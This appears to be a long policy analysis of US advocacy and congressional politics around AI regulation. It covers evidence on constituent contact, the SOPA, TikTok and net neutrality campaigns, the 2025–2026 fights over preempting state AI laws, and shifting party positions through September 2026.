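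Frightening messages may also fail to prompt people to contact Congress. In an experiment with more than 100,000 people, warnings that climate change threatened their food or health made them more concerned about it but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13% to 15%, according to 50CAN. Similarly, the warnings about catastrophic AI risks that worry people most may produce fewer calls.

### What 12 points would mean in the Senate

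If the Michigan effect carried over fully to the US Senate, contact from constituents would raise a senator's chance of voting yes by 12 percentage points. If 20 senators were undecided on an AI testing bill and constituents contacted all of them, the bill would gain an average of 2.4 votes (0.12 × 20).

Those votes matter only if the count is close. Suppose 48 other senators support the bill, 32 oppose it, and without contact each undecided senator is as likely to vote yes as no. The expected total on a motion to end a filibuster is then 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed. Contact raises the expected total to 60.4. If the senators decide independently, the chance of reaching 60 rises from about 25% to 67%. But if only 43 senators start out in favor, contact raises the expected total from 53 to 55.4, and the chance of reaching 60 rises from almost zero to about 2%.

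The effect in the Senate is probably smaller. Senators get far more messages than state legislators, have more staff to advise them and hear more from their party's leaders. Opponents can also organize calls, which none of the experiments included. However, the 12-point figure is an average over all legislators, including many who had already decided. If contact affects only the undecided, its effect on them must be larger than 12 points.

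*Writing your representatives* extrapolates from the state results to Congress by scaling them up for population, then doubling the number of messages needed because Congress is more in the public eye. It estimates that 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote. This is little more than a guess, since no experiment shows how the effect shrinks as mail increases, but it gives a rough idea of how large a campaign might have to be.

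### The website blackouts of January 2012

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate were meant to cut off foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Film studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported them, and PIPA had passed the Senate Judiciary Committee without a dissenting vote. Technology companies and civil liberties groups argued that the bills would lead to censorship of lawful websites and damage the internet's address system. The Senate had scheduled a vote for January 24, 2012, on whether to take up PIPA.

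On January 18 thousands of websites protested. Wikipedia closed its English edition for a day and helped more than 8 million American readers look up their representatives' contact details. Google covered its logo with a black bar and linked to a petition that collected millions of signatures.

ProPublica, a news organization tracking the positions of members of Congress, counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents on January 18, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents a day later. On January 20 Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, postponed the vote and Lamar Smith, the House sponsor, put his bill on hold, and neither bill was revived.

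The protest mainly influenced members who had not yet taken a public position, much as the experiments would suggest. The number of supporters fell by 15 while the number of opponents rose by 70, so at least 55 of the new opponents came from the more than 400 members who had been on neither list. Some cosponsors did withdraw, including the Republican senators Marco Rubio and Roy Blunt.

The timing is better evidence than a simple correlation between calls and votes. Members announced their opposition within hours of the protest, and nothing else that day explains so many announcements. But the bills were already in trouble. The sponsors had agreed the week before to remove the provisions on blocking internet addresses, and the White House had criticized the bills' approach on January 14. Members may have given way more easily because they thought the bills would fail anyway. No one can tell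 how much of the effect came from the calls and how much from Wikipedia's blackout.

### TikTok's prompt to its users

In March 2024, the House was considering a bill that would have required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. On March 7, the day the Energy and Commerce Committee was due to vote, TikTok showed many American users a notice urging them to stop a "shutdown" and helped them call their representative. So many called that some offices could not keep up. Staff reported that many callers were teenagers and that some did not know what the bill was.

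The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day. On March 13 the full House passed it 352 to 65, with 197 Republicans and 155 Democrats in favor and 15 Republicans and 50 Democrats against. In April, Congress put a revised version into a foreign aid package, which the Senate passed 79 to 18. The Senate vote is poor evidence of what senators thought about TikTok, because they were also voting on aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan.

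The bill's supporters cited the calls as a reason to pass it. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who sponsored it, accused TikTok of lying to Americans and interfering with the work of Congress. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's Republican chair, described the campaign as a small taste of how the Chinese Communist Party could use apps it controlled to manipulate people. The sponsors had warned that a foreign adversary could use TikTok to influence American politics, and the company had just shown that it could get a very large number of people to call Congress in one morning.

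The votes don't prove that the calls backfired. Committee members had heard a classified briefing about TikTok that day, and many had probably already decided how to vote. The calls might have won over some of the 65 members who voted no. Without a comparison group, the only safe conclusion is that an enormous number of calls did not prevent a lopsided defeat.

The callers also held the less popular view. In a fall 2023 Pew survey, 38% of adults supported a government ban on TikTok, 27% opposed one and 35% were unsure. A representative who ignored the calls may have been closer to the district's opinion than one who did what the callers asked.

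### The fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The agency had to accept public comments before deciding, and it received about 22 million. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

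Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal, many under the names of real people who had never agreed to them. The firms the campaign hired were supposed to find supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards, but several made up the responses. A 19-year-old college student used software to file another 7.7 million comments in support of the rules, under invented names. The investigation also found that the industry's campaign had sent about half a million fake letters to Congress.

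The fake comments made the total meaningless and real opinion easy to dismiss. Ryan Singel of Stanford University identified about 800,000 comments with unique text and found that 99.7% of them opposed repeal of the net neutrality rules. People who write their own comments are not typical of the public, but a survey also found broad opposition. In December 2017, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave voters arguments for and against repeal, and 83% opposed it, including 75% of Republicans.

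The FCC still voted for repeal that month, with its three Republicans in favor and two Democrats against. Better comments might not have changed the result, because commissioners don't face voters, and an agency has to answer the arguments in comments but doesn't have to side with the majority of them. The chairman, Ajit Pai, had opposed the rules since before the agency adopted them. Congress was only slightly more responsive. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the repeal, with three Republicans joining the Democrats, but the House never voted on it.

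### Why one campaign worked and the others did not

How firmly officials had already taken a position probably mattered most. In 2012, more than 400 members of Congress had no public position on SOPA or PIPA to reverse. By contrast, TikTok's users called members who had heard about the company from intelligence officials for several years, and the FCC's majority had decided before it asked for comments.

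A company's involvement does not by itself discredit the people who call. Google had an obvious commercial interest in defeating SOPA, and a consulting firm recruited every caller in the Michigan experiment. But SOPA's opponents also included volunteer Wikipedia editors, librarians, law professors and groups on both the left and the right, so legislators could not easily attribute the calls to Google alone. TikTok's calls, by contrast, came through its own app on the day of the vote on a bill aimed at the company. The net neutrality comments were even less credible because many were submitted under the names of people who had not written them or did not exist.

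Bipartisan opposition protects legislators who change their minds, though it is not enough to win. Critics of SOPA included the Democrats Ron Wyden and Zoe Lofgren and the Republicans Darrell Issa and Ron Paul, so a member of either party could join them without seeming disloyal. The TikTok bill also had opponents in both parties, but its supporters were just as bipartisan, and President Biden had promised to sign it. Donald Trump came out against banning the app that same week, but most House Republicans voted for the bill anyway. On net neutrality, Republican voters disagreed with Republican officials, but hardly any of those officials broke with their party, so any others who wanted to had little protection.

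Many legislators had not committed to a particular AI testing bill by late 2026, and members of both parties supported some kind of testing. The situation was similar before the blackouts. But a Republican office can easily discount scripted calls from groups associated with the left, and a chatbot company that prompted its users to call Congress would repeat TikTok's mistake. A few dozen constituents who contact an undecided member separately, and can explain in their own words why they care, would be closer to what worked in Michigan.

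## The 2025 and 2026 fight over blocking state AI laws

Between May 2025 and June 2026, Congress and President Trump tried at least four times to stop states from regulating AI. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill on July 1, 2025. That vote is the closest thing to a test of how pressure affects Congress on AI, because state officials, advocacy groups and constituents had all lobbied senators in the weeks before it, and senators voted on the moratorium separately from the rest of the bill.

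### From the House bill to the Senate rewrite

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who proposed in May 2024 that states hold off on regulating AI during a "learning period." Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing on May 8, 2025, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*. On May 22, the House passed the Republican budget bill by a single vote. One provision barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems.

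The House vote shows little about what representatives thought of the moratorium, because it was part of a bill of more than 900 pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said on June 3 that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that organized opposition mostly began after the House vote.

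Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, so they needed only a simple majority but had to satisfy the Byrd rule. On June 5 Cruz's committee therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under the bill, states that regulated AI could not receive any of the $500 million in new funding offered through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays to extend internet access.

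The condition may have put much more than $500 million at stake. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes an early text that might have let the Commerce Department take back a state's share of the program's existing $42.5 billion. The Senate parliamentarian accepted the provision on the weekend of June 21, surprising even lobbyists and senators, but reopened the question on June 26. After that, the text specified that states would risk their share of the $42.5 billion only if they took some of the new money.

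Rural states had the most to lose. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from the program, but the money equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. Some conservatives wanted the moratorium to stop states like California and New York from imposing liberal rules on AI companies. Those states could have refused the money and kept their laws, but poorer Republican states would have found it harder to refuse.

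### The case for the moratorium

Supporters argued that companies could not keep up with fifty sets of rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company would comply with them all (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

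Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of blocking state AI laws to name two that a company could not obey at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, replied that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI, but he gave no example of a direct contradiction. Complying with differing laws can still be expensive. A large company can follow the strictest law everywhere, while a small one may have to pay a lawyer to find out which of the 57 definitions cover its product. Cost is therefore a better argument for blocking state laws than contradictions between them, and it is strongest for small firms.

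Estimates of the total cost are much less reliable. The same trade group calculated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumed preemption would bring.

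Supporters also warned that China would gain if state rules slowed American companies. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told StateScoop that China was pursuing a coordinated national strategy while American firms faced conflicting state rules. But China regulates AI more strictly than the United States, as Obsolete points out, and has still narrowed the gap in capabilities. This shows that a country can have many AI rules and remain competitive, but not that the rules have no drawbacks.

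The industry was divided over the moratorium. American Edge, a group funded largely by Meta, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "far too blunt an instrument" because it would block state laws without any plan for federal rules. Some companies that wanted preemption disliked putting broadband money at risk to get it, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

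### Who put pressure on senators

Much of the opposition came from Republicans outside Congress, and most of it had reached senators before the final weekend:

| When (2025) | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June | 260 state legislators from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) | Asked Congress in a letter to remove the moratorium |
| By late June | About 40 state attorneys general from both parties | Warned that it would cancel laws on deepfakes, rent-setting software and automated phone scams |
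| By late June | More than 140 civil society groups organized by Demand Progress | Announced their opposition |
| Late June | 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas | Wrote to Republican leaders in Congress |
| Last full week of June | Parents of children who had died as a result of online harms | Appealed to legislators to drop it |
| June 30 | More than 130 child-safety, consumer and other groups | Wrote to Senate leaders against a proposed compromise |
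| June 30 | Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, conservative activists | Urged listeners of Bannon's show to phone senators |

Sources differ on how many state attorneys general objected to the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* gives 40, while Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, gave 37 in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (2025). Musicians also objected, partly because they feared for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

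The 260 legislators were fewer than 4% of the roughly 7,400 in the country, and groups such as Encode and Common Sense Media helped organize their letter, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. State officials also had their own reason to object, since the moratorium would have taken away some of their power. Their letters are better evidence of state politicians' views than of voters' views. But a Republican senator may find it easier to oppose a Republican bill when the state's Republican governor already has.

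### How many people called

Davis told Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators." This seems to be the only published figure for calls about the moratorium. No Senate office appears to have published a count that would confirm it, and Davis had an obvious reason to choose an impressive number.

If the figure is right, senators received an average of 90 contacts each, or about 170 each if all the contacts went to the 53 Republicans. Noveck's estimate works out to nearly 600 messages per office each working day, so staff would have easily noticed an extra 170 on one subject without being overwhelmed. In Michigan, as few as 22 calls seemed to change some votes, so 170 could have been enough to change a senator's vote.

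Supporters of AI safety also ran call campaigns, but published no totals. *Americans, we need your help to stop a dangerous AI bill*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, told readers to call their senators every day and gave them a script asking the senator to object under the Byrd rule. It also encouraged them to call Budget Committee members from other states, whose staff would probably have set the messages aside. A commenter warned that daily calls about parliamentary procedure might not change any minds and suggested talking about the harm the provision could do. Common Sense Media's appeal to the Senate had more than 60,000 supporters, but signing an appeal takes less effort than calling.

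Bannon's listeners had an advantage over most of these callers because they were conservatives contacting Republican senators, whose offices could not dismiss them as Democratic activists.

### The compromise and its collapse

On Thursday, June 26, news broke that Blackburn had asked Majority Leader John Thune to take the moratorium out of the bill. The Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed her letter. By Sunday, however, Blackburn had agreed to a compromise with Cruz that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. She hoped in part that Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

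The exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. But states had written many of these laws specifically to deal with AI, so almost by definition they burdened AI more than other technology. A company could have argued in court that the ELVIS Act, for example, did not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed out the problem on Sunday night, and advocacy groups sent its analysis to Senate leaders the next day.

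In Nguyen's account of Monday, June 30, Davis phoned Bannon at about 8 a.m. and took over the first hour of Bannon's show, *War Room*, to attack the compromise. Bannon then spoke to Blackburn and promised that his audience would support her. At around 6 p.m. he announced that she had changed her mind. She confirmed it at 8 p.m. and an hour later filed an amendment to remove the whole provision, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, also signed on that evening.

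Supporters of the moratorium still hoped Trump would save it. Cruz said the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement," and lobbyists expected a public endorsement at about 1 a.m. Davis had been urging the White House to stay quiet, and no endorsement came. The Senate voted after 4 a.m. Even Cruz voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, voted against it.

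### Why the vote was so lopsided

Public opinion does not explain the timing well. Most voters opposed the moratorium in both the Echelon and YouGov polls, as did about half of Republicans, but they could hardly have changed their minds between Sunday, when the compromise seemed to have enough votes, and early Tuesday. Opinion may instead have made senators reluctant to defend the moratorium in public. Cruz admitted that many senators would have preferred not to take a position on it, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

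Pressure from Republican state officials raises the same timing problem, since nearly all of it came before the compromise. It probably mattered earlier, by making the vote close. Republicans held 53 seats, and the 47 members of the Democratic caucus were expected to vote together against the moratorium, so four Republican votes would be enough to remove it. By late June, three Republicans had asked for its removal and two more, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had voiced concerns. By appealing to states' rights, state officials had given all five a conservative reason to break with their party.

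Blackburn's change of side fits the timing best. If she had kept supporting the compromise, the Democrats, Hawley, Paul and Collins would have had 50 votes to remove it, one short of the 51 they needed unless the vice president broke the tie in their favor. This assumes that Collins would have voted for removal anyway and that no other Republican would have joined them, and neither is certain. Cruz also blamed Blackburn's withdrawal, saying that the compromise could otherwise have "passed easily".

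The reason Blackburn changed her mind is less clear. Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the collapse. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her, and Blackburn cited "problems with the language." These accounts are compatible, because the legal analysis gave her a reason to withdraw and the callers showed her that conservatives would approve. The calls were only part of the pressure, which also included private conversations with activists and letters from organized groups.

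Once Blackburn and Collins had joined the Democrats, Hawley and Paul, the amendment had enough votes to pass. If any of the other 48 Republicans who voted for removal had stuck with the moratorium, they would have taken an unpopular position for nothing. Cruz, the clearest example, had written the Senate version and was still trying to save it on Monday night, so he can't have been persuaded that the moratorium was a bad idea.

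Other votes in the same session suggest how unusual this was. According to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), no Democratic proposal got more than 50 votes in a roll call, and most got 47 to 49. Republicans stuck together through a long night of votes on Medicaid, food aid and clean energy, but they gave up on the moratorium after losing four of their own members, one of whom had offered a Republican amendment they could vote for.

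Constituents' calls may therefore have helped change one or two decisive votes, but the result is not evidence that they changed 99. The vote is also a special case because the callers wanted senators to remove a provision, which took 51 votes. Passing an AI safety law would require the support of 60 senators, the House and the president.

### Opposing the moratorium and opposing preemption

Many of the 99 senators would have supported some other federal override of state AI laws. Blackburn, who sponsored the amendment, wrote a week later that states should be free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" such as her child safety bill. The Daily BS's *Ted Cruz fears GOP senators attempt to scrap provision in Trump's megabill* (2025) reports that she had earlier suggested a two-year pause. She objected to removing state protections before federal ones were ready.

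The moratorium covered nearly every kind of state AI law, offered no federal rules in exchange and put broadband money at risk. A different proposal could avoid these features. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the threat to broadband money backfired because opponents could warn states that the full $42 billion was at risk.

Transformer argues that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. This is speculative, but Blackburn's behavior supports it. She accepted the compromise when she thought it protected children and musicians, and withdrew when she learned it might not. Laws on catastrophic AI risks had no comparable defender among the decisive Republicans. The opposing coalition was also easier to hold together because its members only had to agree on opposing the moratorium. In *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political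 Era*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said it is easy to agree on what people don't want and harder to say what they do.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, supporters tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into the annual defense bill. UnHerd (2025) describes it as the same policy, so the main change was that senators would no longer have had to vote on it separately. Trump, who had stayed silent in July, openly endorsed the idea.

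But Democrats could filibuster a defense bill, which gave them more power than they had over the budget bill. Senator Ed Markey's office released a letter urging Democrats to oppose the entire defense bill if it included the moratorium. Many of the same Republicans also opposed the moratorium, including Hawley, Paul, Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. The moratorium was left out of the bill, but there was no recorded vote to show how many senators had changed their minds.

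Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws also lose access to some of their broadband money. Cruz had proposed a similar penalty, but this time the money came from the existing program, and the executive branch would judge which laws were onerous.

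The order does not itself cancel any state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has to persuade judges that each law is invalid, or make states give up their laws first.

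Colorado may have weakened its 2024 AI Act because the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it removed many of the safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had already amended the act once, so they might have weakened it again even without the lawsuits. In Connecticut, by contrast, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that month despite the industry's request for a veto.

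In July the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, proposing a policy statement that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

### A narrower override in the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal safety rules in return. Obernolte had supported that moratorium, but he said in February 2025 that Congress can't "preempt something with nothing."

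Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists some of the laws affected. The draft would have preempted California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of its law on watermarks. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," with state attorneys general enforcing the new federal standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

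Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would make existing state protections a ceiling that no state could raise. That week, his group had launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan, who represents part of the state, to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to reject the preemption clause. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from the Office of Senator Michael Moore, lists 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The legislators warned that the clause would override state rules on training AI with copyrighted work or images of child abuse, and that companies would use it in court against laws it was not meant to cover. Moore called the clause the fourth attempt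 in just over a year to take away the states' authority.

The letter had 57 fewer signers than the 2025 letter, with a quarter fewer Republicans and a fifth fewer Democrats. Some legislators may have objected less to a narrower, shorter override, but the organizers may also have had less time to collect names. Signers were still evenly split between the parties, even though the proposal now had a Democratic sponsor and Trump had spent months campaigning for preemption.

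### How the proposals changed

Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It explicitly protects state laws on minors, on companies and people who use AI, and on the state's own purchases. It also protects laws that apply to everyone.

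On November 19, after Democrats won the House, Trahan released an outline that went further. It calls for "floor preemption," under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Length | Federal rules in return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI | 10 years | None | Passed the House |
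| Senate version, June 2025 | The same, in states that took new broadband money | 10 years | None | Replaced in the compromise |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | The same, with disputed exemptions | 5 years | None | Withdrawn; Senate then voted 99 to 1 for removal |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Reportedly much the same as before | – | None reported | Left out of the bill |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Those the administration challenges successfully | No end date | None | In effect |
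| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Safety rules for large developers | Revised |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas | – | Safety rules for frontier developers | In committee |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Those weaker than the federal law | – | Safety rules for frontier developers | Full text not released |

In Congress, the proposals covered fewer state laws after most of these setbacks, and from June 2026 they included federal rules. The exception was the defense bill, where supporters tried to pass the same policy through different legislation. Pressure from opponents probably explains some of the narrowing, especially between June and July 2026, when the new bill protected several kinds of law that the state legislators had worried about. The shift to a federal floor is more likely to reflect the election,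 because Trahan will be in the majority from January and will depend less on Republican votes.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws, and no court has ruled decisively on the administration's legal theories. A federal floor might satisfy many of the state officials who fought the moratorium, though someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. It would help companies that want a single set of rules much less, since they would still have to follow the strictest states' laws. Trump would also have to sign it, and the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in the framework it published in March.

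## How party positions on AI regulation moved from 2023 to 2026

Few prominent Republicans in Congress changed sides on AI regulation between 2023 and 2026, but their party's position moved because Donald Trump began to speak for the party. After losing the White House, Democrats no longer had a single administration's policy to defend, and some came to want much stricter rules than President Biden had imposed.

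### Before the parties had positions

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, opened the first of nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. He organized them with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer asked the executives at the first forum, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. All of them raised their hands, though nobody had proposed a rule for them to support or oppose. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in AI funding and left most decisions about regulation to committees.

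Other early efforts were also bipartisan. Days before the first forum, Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a license, which is stricter than most bills before Congress in 2026. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a milder bill that November. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in early 2024.

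Biden gave his party a position on AI regulation when he signed an executive order on October 30, 2023. Among other things, he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Leading Republicans opposed the order. Ted Cruz objected that it would hold back innovation, and Trump promised at a rally in Iowa that December to cancel it.

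In July 2024 Republicans put the promise into their platform, calling Biden's order "dangerous" and accusing him of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. That language suggests partisan rivalry, as does Trump's view of AI at the time. In February 2024 he told Fox Business that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there, so he evidently disliked Biden's order without thinking the technology was safe.

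Donors are a weaker explanation for the original promise. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who later funded the super PAC Leading the Future, endorsed Trump in July 2024, seven months after he made the promise. David Sacks, a technology investor who later became Trump's AI adviser, held a fundraiser for him in June 2024. Donations could still have helped put the promise in the platform and keep it there.

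### Trump's first year back in office

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered his staff to write a plan for American dominance in AI. The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23. Most of its more than 90 recommendations were about removing rules, building data centers and exporting American technology. The plan recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. But it still included some testing, recommending that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

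Congress didn't vote on the plan, but Republican senators showed their support in other ways, such as at a hearing that Ted Budd of North Carolina led with the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*). Members of both parties could still agree on rules for particular harms. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored a bill against publishing sexual images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

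Rivalry with Democrats explains the repeal of Biden's order better than it explains the White House's later opposition to Republican proposals. If Trump had objected only to a Democratic rule, he could have replaced it with a Republican one. Instead, Republican lawmakers repeatedly tried to restrain the industry over job losses and child safety, and the White House rebuffed them every time, according to Fortune (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that Sacks and other advisers also opposed laws written by Republican state legislators, arguing that the laws burdened innovation.

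Industry influence and competition with China could each explain this resistance, and they usually favor the same policies. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists both among the reasons AI appeals to Trump, along with a booming stock market and data center construction. Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell some of its more advanced chips to China helps to separate the two explanations, because Nvidia wanted the sales and many China hawks in Congress did not. He may have believed, as Nvidia argued, that China would otherwise build its own industry faster. Still, a president concerned mainly with staying ahead of China would have had good reason to refuse.

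### Republicans who want limits

Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon all want limits on AI companies, for somewhat different reasons. Hawley distrusts large technology firms and worries about national security, while Blackburn has mostly defended children and musicians. Bannon attacks the industry on populist grounds. He holds no office, so his views are pressure on the party rather than part of its position.

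In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed an open letter asking for government security testing and approval of AI models, according to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative news outlets. Trump granted a small part of their request on June 2, when he signed the order on voluntary 30-day model reviews.

Some Republicans who were less hostile to the industry also doubted the president's attempt to override state laws. The Washington news site NOTUS quotes a memo warning Republicans that the subject was "politically fraught" and advising them to show young voters that the party did not side with large technology companies. Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah thought the federal government might learn from the states how to regulate AI. He admitted that he didn't know how much the issue disturbed the average person, so he was not simply following what he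 took to be public opinion.

The split among Republicans does not divide Trump's loyalists from his critics. At least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed Trump's suggestion that the federal government take shares in the largest AI companies, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. Hawley and Cruz, who disagree about safety rules, both objected to government ownership.

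### Democrats without a president

Democrats in Congress range from supporters of a limited federal standard to advocates of halting advanced AI development. Lori Trahan is closest to the first group. Her bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte relies mainly on public disclosure, though she said in September 2026 that it should "just be the start." Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with Senate Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

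Many of their colleagues are somewhere in between. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. Others are more concerned about the economy. Mark Kelly has proposed a tax on AI companies' profits to retrain people who lose their jobs, and Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warn that AI will widen inequality, according to the Daily Herald. Sara Jacobs, who helps lead an AI working group for centrist House Democrats, told the paper that neither party's coalition had a uniform view on technology.

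Losing the presidency probably made these differences among Democrats easier to see. While Biden was in office, congressional Democrats had an administration policy to defend, and a bill to pause AI would have embarrassed him. From 2025 they were free of that constraint, and they did not need to agree on one bill because they controlled neither chamber and could not have passed it.

### September 2026, day by day

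Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months as a researcher, giving up his equity. On September 8, he posted that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%.

By Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but including a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill for a pause. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the House bill on shutdown powers, was more cautious, writing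 that "we need AI to flourish."

Coxon's post prompted members to speak up more than it changed their positions. Ted Lieu, Moran's Democratic cosponsor, promoted the bill they had already introduced, and he had already privately suggested a select committee to his party's leaders. Members had also been discussing their fears about AI for some time, including at an earlier House roundtable where their concerns included its use in the war with Iran, according to an article posted by Rep. Min's office.

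On Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and by Sunday the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slowing down. Johnson responded that day in two television interviews, which Phifer (2026) describes in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. He rejected an emergency halt and said the companies should take the lead. But he also said that "we have to put up some guardrails" and that he would call the House back for a vote if it had a solution.

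Calls for safeguards came from both parties. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member, also asked for guardrails, but wanted them designed so that China would not win the AI race (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026)).

Trump escalated his attack on the warnings about AI on September 14. In a series of posts, he called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax and called himself the "Hoax Buster." He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That afternoon he phoned in to a technology conference during an interview with Nvidia's chief executive and told the audience that the robots would not take over. The week before, Sacks and his podcast cohosts had suggested that the backlash was a coordinated operation tied to the election.

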